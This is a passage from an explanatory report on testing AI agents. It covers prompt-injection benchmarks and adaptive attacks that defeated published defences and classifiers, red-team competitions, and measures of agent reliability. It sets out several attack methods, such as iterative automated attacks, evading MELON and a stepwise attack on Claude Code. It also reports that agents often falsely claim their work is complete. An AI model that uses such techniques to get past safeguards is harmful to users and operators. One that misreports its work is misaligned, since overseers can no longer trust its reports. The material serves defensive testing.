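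When people ask a coding tool for security features without naming the libraries to use, the tool chooses them, and each library it installs can have flaws that do not appear in the generated code. The researchers recommend naming the libraries and auditing whatever the tool installs.

This precaution takes little effort for a programmer who uses a coding agent, but it shows little about guidance for human builders. The applications were not agents, and fewer reported findings do not necessarily mean fewer successful attacks. A coding tool also always receives the instructions in its prompt, while a busy programmer may never open a security guide.

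Researchers could test builders directly by asking programmers to build the shop's support agent. They could randomly give each programmer an ordinary framework, the same framework with a security guide, or a framework whose refund tool will not run until the programmer sets a limit. They could then send each finished agent the email with the white text and compare how much money it pays out. The password studies suggest that the required limit would help most where programmers had not thought about security. But some programmers might set it to a million dollars just to clear the error message, and nobody yet knows how many would.

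## Experiments that test defences against prompt injection

Many researchers have tested the defences that builders can install, but few have tested the builders themselves. In a typical experiment, researchers attack an agent and count how often it does what the attacker wants. Most builders have to rely on published results, because only about one in twenty of the public projects that Dai and colleagues examined had tests of this kind. Published results are easy to misread. For example, 0.05% of attacks on one 2026 model succeeded in its maker's test, but in another test, an attacker who got 15 tries succeeded 20% of the time.

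### How the experiments work

Each test case combines a user task, an attacker's goal and a place to put the attacker's text. For the shop's support agent, the user task might be to answer a complaint about a broken lamp. The attacker's goal might be a $4,500 refund, and the attacker's text would go in the body of the email. Researchers run the agent on many such cases in a simulated shop, then check the simulated payment system to see what it did. They use three measures:

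- *Success without attack* is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- *Success under attack* is the share of user tasks it still completes correctly when the attacker's text is present.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose the agent handles 45 of 50 ordinary emails correctly. With attacks added to the same emails, it handles 38 correctly and pays the attacker in four cases, an attack success rate of 8%. In the other eight, the attacker gets nothing, but the customer doesn't get a proper answer. A defence that rejected every email would have an attack success rate of 0%, and only the other two measures, the shares of emails handled correctly with and without attacks, would show that it was useless.

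### AgentDojo and what came after it

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, became the model for this kind of experiment. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking. Researchers pair these tasks with attackers' goals, and the software checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

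AgentDojo's weakness is that it comes only with fixed attacks, which use the same wording against every agent. New defences quickly beat these attacks, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still use AgentDojo's tasks, but many now supply their own attacks.

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that includes coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The benchmark also requires an attack to leave the user no clue in the agent's final reply that anything went wrong.

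Even a large benchmark can miss some kinds of attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks into categories by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the planted text, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. They found that 13% of the possible pairings of these categories appeared in none of the nine benchmarks they examined. When they generated variations on 40 AgentDojo cases, they found successful attacks that the original cases had not revealed.

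### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Training has to teach a model to treat each piece of text according to the label that shows where it came from. The model is trained on examples in which the sources conflict and rewarded for following the right one. For example, the reward would go to answering a complaint about a lamp and ignoring a hidden line about a manager's approval.

Results depend heavily on the attacks used in the test. AgentDojo's fixed attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections using prepared examples. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% by tuning attacks to the model.

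OpenAI now trains its models against an attacker that improves along with them. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a model trained to write injections, which earns a reward when an attack works. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. It also attacked an agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, cutting the price of one item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

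GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained against GPT-Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI says the training did not reduce the model's general ability or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The failure rate is a large improvement, but the test uses the same attacker as the training. It also covers only direct injections, while the shop's agent receives indirect ones by email.

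According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. If those figures are right, the model failed about 3% of the indirect tests, nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that agents became easier to hijack after training on more attacks, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

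### Marking untrusted text

Builders who can't train a model can change how the harness presents text to it. In *spotlighting*, the harness uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Microsoft uses spotlighting alongside a classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In *prompt sandwiching*, the harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model is less likely to lose track of the request. The shop's programmers could add either in a few lines of code.

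In tests by Nasr and colleagues, spotlighting worked best on GPT-5 Mini, where it reduced the success rate of an automated, adaptive attacker from 75% to 47%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate fell from 100% to 99%. Human attackers also tried GPT-5 Mini with and without spotlighting, at two levels of reasoning effort. Fewer than 1% of their submissions succeeded in each case, and spotlighting gave no consistent benefit. Spotlighting adds almost no overhead, so a builder may as well use it, but it doesn't justify relaxing a refund limit.

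### Classifiers on inputs and actions

An input classifier reads incoming text before the agent's model does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Many are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. An action classifier checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it seems dangerous or unrelated to the user's request.

A strict classifier also blocks legitimate work. PIGuard was the most effective of the four input classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reduced the adaptive attacker's success rate from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%, which is probably too low for a business to keep using it.

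Input classifiers have particular trouble with attacks that read like normal correspondence, as the EchoLeak email did. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. Detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. One such email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI therefore also recommends deterministic limits on what a deceived agent can do, such as a cap on refunds.

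Anthropic has reported much better results for its own classifiers. According to its system card for Claude Opus 5, attacks on the model in browser-agent tests succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards. With safeguards that scan incoming text and check the agent's actions, the rate fell to zero across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents encounter, and real attackers don't choose their scenarios at random.

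Anthropic hired an outside firm to test auto mode, the automated check that replaced most approval requests in Claude Code. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and reported a success rate of 0.00%, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026). The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this product and succeeded in roughly 60–80% of a small number of attempts. His web page led the agent through reasonable-looking steps, the last of which ran his code, without ever telling it to do anything harmful.

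### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Rehberger's result fits a pattern that Nasr and colleagues had found a year earlier. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Ten were meant to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to produce forbidden content. The defences relied on special prompts, training, classifiers or tests kept secret from the attacker.

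The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. In their main automated method for attacking agents, a language model wrote text and the researchers ran the agent on it. A second model scored how close the attack came to working, and the first model used the result to write better versions, with up to 800 tries per case. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents by hand.

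Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time, and human attackers beat every defence they faced. The table shows the success rates of automated attacks on AgentDojo for two models. "Fixed" is a standard AgentDojo attack, and "adaptive" is the automated search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
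| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Results for GPT-5 Mini show why tests with fixed attacks can mislead. The standard attack never worked on the model, even with no defence, so a builder could have added any of these defences and reported an attack success rate of zero. The adaptive attacker succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. Old attacks stop working as models change. Designers also often use known attacks to develop defences, so a low attack success rate may show only that the defence stops those attacks.

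Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker had information about how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and flags a possible attack if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. Against a Llama model defended by MELON, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without this information. With it, the attacker learned to write text that made the agent act differently in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

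Unlike a dishonest customer of the shop, these attackers could watch the agent's responses, and in the classifier tests they also saw how confident the classifier was. But they often needed few tries. Successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting took a median of 14 tries, and a fraudster could easily send that many emails.

People found some weaknesses that the automated search missed. In 29 cases that both attacked, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every case. The most successful person who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded far more often than human testers on the same set of scenarios. Automated attackers may now outperform most people, but other builders can't use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it internal.

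The study excluded designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted text, because their structure alone would have blocked most of the attacks.

### Public competitions

Larger competitions have tested models from many companies at once. In the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, members of the public attacked agents built on 22 models between 8 March and 6 April 2025. The security company Gray Swan hosted the challenge, and the UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it together with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the rules described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), participants did not know which model they were attacking. They could type an attack into a chat or plant it in data that the agent would read.

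The competition also produced a benchmark called ART that Anthropic later used to test its models. According to the news site TechFeed, Claude models eventually resisted almost all of ART's attacks, and Anthropic replaced the benchmark.

Gray Swan ran a follow-up competition on indirect injection, again with the UK institute and also with its US counterpart, CAISI. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that used tools, as the shop's agent does, were more vulnerable on average (4.8%) than agents that operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%). In both competitions, a model's family and training seemed to matter more for its resistance than its general ability did.

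A model can look safe or unsafe depending on whether successful attacks are counted by attempt or by scenario. Only one in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The scenario figure is more relevant to a builder whose attackers can keep trying.

Dziemian and colleagues then took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A builder who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weak ones will learn very little about its security. Some attacks worked widely with small changes in wording, and one template succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

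The researchers call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. This is only partly convincing, because participants varied in skill and the rates include rough drafts they never submitted for judging. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably exceed these rates.

Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition with new scenarios and models, and AI companies have started to use it before releasing models. Reflection, which makes open-weight models, lists a test from the arena and a public bug bounty in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

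### Results from 2026 system cards

AI companies publish some injection results in system cards, which are reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Company | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
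| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic helped develop this benchmark with Gray Swan and the UK and US institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to TechFeed. If the attacks were fixed in advance, the results show how models cope with existing attacks, and an attacker who designed new ones for Opus 5 might succeed much more often. The gap between 2% and 20% is still large enough to suggest a real difference between models on this kind of test.

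VentureBeat compared the documents available from AI companies in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of injection attacks rose with more attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

A model may also have no known failures because the tests were too easy. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests agents on longer business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only benchmark known to have produced successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company benefits from this claim, so a builder should not treat it as settled.

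### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attack on the shop's agent has a 1% chance of success. By the same calculation as for the classifier that caught 95% of malicious emails, the attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If each prompt injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and over 99% with 500. An attacker can send 500 emails at almost no cost, so a low success rate per attempt can still make a successful attack nearly certain.

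Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, ten and 100 attempts on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. The middle column shows what the formula would predict from the single-attempt rate:

| Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

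The measured rate rises more slowly because some cases are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard case and will probably fail again.

As an extreme example, suppose the shop receives 100 kinds of email, and its agent always falls for an injection in one kind and never in the others. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, and an attacker who tries each kind once is certain to succeed, but the formula gives 63% for both.

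Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their chances on later attempts. The shop can lower those chances by noticing a run of strange emails and blocking the sender. The 63% therefore illustrates how small risks add up over repeated attempts, but it isn't a forecast. Builders can only find out what happens over 100 attempts by running that many.

### Why scores from different tests cannot be ranked together

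Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time when they were single, direct attacks by the attacker that OpenAI used in training, and 20.0% of the time, or 400 times as often, when they were indirect and had 15 tries each. Opus 5 was also tested against the indirect attacks, and its rate was 2.0%, a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Comparing that 2.0% with the 0.05% from the other test would make GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly appear 40 times safer than Opus 5.

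Even models from the same company can rank differently from one test to another. On the 15-attempt benchmark, attacks succeeded less than half as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, they succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. A builder who used only the first test to choose between them for a browser agent would pick the model that did worse in the browser test.

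A model's settings can also affect how well it resists attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) covers a study of attacks that users type into a conversation. Switching on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single messages but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models, about 8%, when attackers could continue the conversation. These attacks were not indirect injections, so the numbers don't apply to the shop's agent, but the changes in ranking are a reason to be cautious about any single test.

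Adaptive tests are hard to compare even when they use the same tasks, because the attacker writes different attacks for each model. A weak or unlucky attacker makes a model look more secure than it is. Comparisons are most useful when they test the models on the same tasks and attacks, with the same settings, number of attempts and definition of success.

### How builders can test their own agents

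Published scores can help the shop choose a model, but they cannot show whether its agent will pay a fraudulent refund. The shop's programmers can test that themselves:

1. *Test the whole agent with its own tools.* The programmers should run their real harness, with its real instructions and limits, on a dummy payment account. The harness can matter as much as the model. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, planted instructions in the descriptions of MCP tools and tried them on seven applications. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while Cursor was highly susceptible.

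2. *Use the shop's own data and risks.* The tests should include realistic customer emails with the personal details replaced. The programmers can list what an attacker might want, such as an excessive refund, another customer's address or a false note in the agent's memory. They should then plant text everywhere an outsider can write, including attachments and order comments. They also need ordinary emails with no attack, to measure how much legitimate work the defences block.

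3. *Check what happened, not what the agent reported.* Code should look for a payment in the dummy account or an email in the outbox. Nasr and colleagues found that models used as judges can be unreliable, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

4. *Bring in testers who adapt.* Testers should know how the defences work, see the agent's tool calls and change their attacks after each failure. The person who wrote a defence is a good first tester, because they probably know its weak points. An outsider should try next, and an automated attacker can add many more attempts. Dziemian and colleagues have published their competition's test software, though not most of the attacks. The programmers should count different methods of attack separately, because 1,000 versions of one trick are really one finding.

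5. *Repeat every attack.* A model can resist an attack once and obey it the next time. The programmers should record the success rate for a single attempt and the share of scenarios in which an attack worked at least once in, say, ten or 100 attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, which would give an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance.

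6. *Run the tests again after every change.* The programmers should add every attack that has ever succeeded to their prompt regression tests, because a change can make an old attack work again. But a saved collection is itself a fixed set of attacks, so the shop also needs new adaptive tests whenever it changes the model or gives the agent more power.

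## Experiments that measure reliability, and how to test for it

Even without an attacker, an agent may handle the same email correctly one day and wrongly the next. Researchers measure this inconsistency by running each task several times. Many benchmarks run each task only once and report the average success rate, which cannot show whether an agent always fails at the same few tasks or fails occasionally at every task.

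### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose the shop tests two support agents on ten kinds of email. Agent A always handles eight kinds correctly and always fails on the other two. Agent B handles each kind correctly 80% of the time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| All five of five runs succeed (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
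| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over the tasks. Suppose agent A always succeeds on eight of ten tasks and always fails on the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of succeeding on each run of every task. Agent A's pass^5 is 0.80, and agent B's is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

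Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on each task. An agent that fails at everything has perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The shop can use agent A if its programmers can recognise the two kinds of email it fails on. The harness can then send those emails to staff and leave the rest to the agent. The programmers can also reproduce each failure and test whether a fix works. Agent B fails on one email in five, and it could be any email, so staff would have to check them all.

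Agent B is the better choice when failed attempts do no harm and the builder can tell which attempts succeeded. For example, a programming agent can try five times and keep the version that passes the tests. This doesn't work for the shop's refunds, because every attempt pays out money.

A builder has to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training customer-facing agents, estimates pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Four successes in five runs give a pass^3 of 4/10, or 0.40. Cubing the 80% success rate gives 0.51, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. Outcome consistency has a similar bias. With five runs per task, agent B would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because a few runs often have the same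 outcome by chance.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, split reliability into four dimensions that they drew from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

| Dimension | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How much outcomes, actions and costs varied over five runs of each task | Low for all models |
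| Robustness | Success under faults, changed data formats or reworded requests, as a share of normal success | High for faults and formats, mixed for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence, which it rated from 0 to 100 after each task, matched its results | Better in recent models, with gaps |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how badly, as judged by GPT-4o | Fewer violations in recent models |

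They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Software then compares the final state of the airline's database with the correct one.

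Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Agents were much more accurate on this corrected set, and their confidence matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes a correct agent look overconfident.

The researchers averaged consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They left safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. This score rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

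*Consistency.* Outcomes varied even though the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero wherever they could. Small numerical differences on a provider's servers can still change what a model writes. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task.

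*Faults.* The researchers' code gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout, a server error or a garbled response. Most models lost little accuracy. But in the published pseudocode, the harness retries up to three times before the agent sees the fault, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore sees a fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), and in about four out of five runs with ten tool calls, it would see none. So the result is better evidence that retries work than that models cope well with errors.

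*Rewording.* GPT-4o rewrote each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Most of the leading models performed well on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA. An agent with few possible actions may recover from a slight misreading, whereas one that can search the whole web can take many steps based on it.

An agent is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Recent models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. But on τ-bench, almost all the agents were still badly overconfident, and most agents' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures. So the shop should not use an agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds staff review.

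*Safety.* The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the shop's main worry. Most violations counted as low or medium in severity, but the scale was lenient. The final calculation counted scores that the judge's instructions described as "medium" as low, and those described as "high" as medium.

### Whether more capable models will be reliable anyway

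In the paper's appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. One is that reliability needs no separate measurement because a sufficiently capable model will be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right is also consistent, but reply that current agents are far from always right, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The objection largely holds for an agent that averages 99%. By the definition of outcome consistency, such an agent must score at least 0.96, whatever its mix of tasks, so measuring consistency separately would add little. But an agent that averages 80% can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1, as agents A and B show.

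The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that gives the same ideas every time is not very useful. The researchers reply that builders can leave out measures that don't suit their product, or give them less weight. But builders then have to look at the separate measures, which makes the overall score less useful for choosing a model.

The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and that GPT-4o's safety judgements may be unreliable. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be in products that use a higher one.

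### Results for newer models

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers newer models, which attempted each of 507 simulated business tasks 20 times. Many could complete a task at least once but not dependably:

| Model | At least one success in 20 runs | Estimated chance of 20 successes in 20 runs (pass^20) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
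| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The last column is slightly generous. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, which is 8.7% of them.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra was second, at 46.9%, but fifth in average success, so models still rank differently on reliability than on accuracy.

These results also suggest that OpenAI's models have recently become more reliable. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, average success rose by 12 percentage points, from 46.3% to 58.3%, while pass^20 rose by 35 points. The gain in average success is too small to explain the rise in pass^20 unless the model also became more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do. The results cover only one benchmark and one company's models, but they are a reason not to assume that the slow progress up to mid-2026 has continued.

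The most consistent model may not be the one that can solve the most tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), agents attempted each difficult programming task five times. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, varied the most on individual tasks but had the most stable overall score from one run of the benchmark to the next, because its good and bad results on different tasks cancelled out in the average.

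Some failures recur in a recognisable group of tasks, as agent A's do. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests decisions in multi-stage analytical work. In its "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents failed at least one of their three attempts at every task. A builder who found this pattern could send tasks in that category to people.

Newer models also handle hazards in their environment less well than the earlier fault tests suggest. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares clean tasks with versions that contain hazards. The five models that did best on the clean tasks succeeded on 92.9% of them, but on only 46.3% of the hazardous versions. Retrying helped little. Given four attempts at each hazardous version, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on only 44% of them, compared with 93% of the clean tasks in a single attempt.

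### How errors build up over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without an error. This assumes that errors are independent and that one error ruins the task.

This estimate is too pessimistic when the agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If the agent repairs half of them before they do damage, the chance of success rises to 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 95%. Recovery is most likely when an error produces a clear signal and the agent can undo the step. If the support agent asks for order 4471 instead of 4417 and the tool reports that no such order exists, the agent can reread the email. If order 4471 does exist and the agent pays the refund on it, the agent gets no sign of the mistake and may be unable to get the money back.

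The calculation can also be too optimistic, because one mistake can lead to others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which agents ran a simulated vending business over a long period. Every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and never recovered. An agent in such a loop no longer has a 99% chance of getting the next step right.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026), a review, warns against multiplying the reliabilities of separate components without evidence that they fail independently. This is especially risky when one agent checks another. Suppose the support agent is wrong about 5% of emails, and the shop adds a second agent to check its work that is also wrong about 5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.25% of emails. But if the two use the same model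 and misread the same emails, both could be wrong about nearly 5%. The review cites experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

Builders can avoid most of these assumptions by measuring whole tasks. The per-step calculation is still a good reason to keep tasks short. Most of the teams interviewed about production agents did keep them short.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

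Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the system's operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. For example, "the support agent is 95% reliable" means little unless the shop also states that the agent, with a particular model and set of instructions, correctly handled 95 of 100 English-language emails about orders under $200.

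The definition of success should cover how the agent works as well as the result. If the agent pays the correct $45 without checking whether the shop has already refunded the order, it has failed even if no harm follows. If it can't tell whether the lamp was broken and hands the case to staff, it has succeeded. The programmers should still count these handovers, because an agent could otherwise score 100% by handing every email to staff.

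The shop can build its first tests from past emails. Two people should separately work out the correct result for each email, then discuss any disagreement. This takes time, but nearly half of the τ-bench airline tasks had errors that made the scores misleading.

### Grading the outcome and the steps

As in the attack tests, an outcome grader is code that checks the state of the system after a run rather than relying on the agent's claims. For the lamp email, it would check that the payment system contains one refund of $45 on order 4417 and nothing else. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test of Claude Code with ten models in which three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

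A trajectory grader checks the steps in the log. Code can confirm that the agent looked up the order before requesting the refund, never opened another customer's record and made no more than, say, 15 tool calls. The grader should not require one exact sequence of steps, because agents often vary the order of their actions. A test that rejects harmless changes will produce false alarms, and people will start to ignore it.

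Some requirements, such as whether a reply answers the customer's question, are hard to check with code. Many builders use a second model as a judge for these. The judge needs testing too:

- *Compare it with people.* Staff can label 200 transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The programmers should then count the violations it missed and the false alarms it raised separately. If 5% of transcripts contain a violation, a judge that never reports one agrees with the staff 95% of the time.
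- *Plant known mistakes.* Real violations may be too rare to test the judge properly. The programmers can add transcripts with a wrong refund or a leaked address and see how many it catches.
- *Give it specific rules.* Rabanser and colleagues told their judge which behaviour was acceptable as well as what to report. For example, an agent that refuses a cancellation the airline's policy forbids has not broken a rule.
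- *Keep it fixed.* If the shop changes the judge's model at the same time as the agent's, it can't tell which change moved the score. It should compare any new judge with the staff's labels before using it.

### Injecting faults and rewording requests

Tests under normal conditions may take a long time to reveal how an agent handles rare problems. Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which creates the conditions most likely to cause failures. Engineers can run many more tasks than usual, feed the agent difficult or faulty inputs, or disrupt the tools it uses.

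To test the shop's agent, the programmers can put a small piece of code between the harness and each tool, and have it cause one fault at a time:

| Injected fault | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| The payment tool pays but then times out | The customer receives one refund, however often the harness or agent retries |
| The order system returns an error three times | The agent passes the case to staff and does not invent an order |
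| The order system returns only half a record | The agent does not guess the missing price |
| A price field changes from dollars to cents | The harness still refuses to refund more than the customer paid |

The first fault is the most dangerous because the agent sees a failure even though the payment succeeded. The programmers should run these tests both with the harness's normal retries and with retries turned off. If the retries hide nearly every fault, the programmers will learn little about what the agent does when a fault reaches it. The log should show how many faults reached the agent.

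Programmers can use these tests to compare versions of the agent and to check that it fails safely. The failure rate in the tests doesn't predict the rate in normal operation, because the programmers have made faults far more common than usual.

Rewording tests take less work. A model can rewrite each test email in several ways, with typos, missing punctuation or a long story about the customer's holiday, while keeping the facts the same. Someone should check the rewrites, because they can change the facts by accident. One published example from Rabanser and colleagues turns three checked bags into "a few bags with me---three total", which could mean hand luggage. If an agent then books the wrong number of checked bags, the test's wording is at least part of the cause.

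### Regression runs after a change

According to Pan and colleagues, any change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier evidence about the parts it affects. The shop should therefore rerun its prompt regression tests after each change, including updates from the model provider. It should compare the results email by email, because the average can stay the same when a new version fixes ten kinds of email and breaks ten others.

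A small change in the average may be luck. If the old version succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and the new one in 85, the margin of error on that difference is about nine percentage points, so the test can't show that the new version is worse. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real drop from 90% to 85%, the shop would need roughly 700 independent runs of each version. It needs far fewer runs to notice that the agent has started failing every email about late deliveries, which is another reason to compare tests individually.

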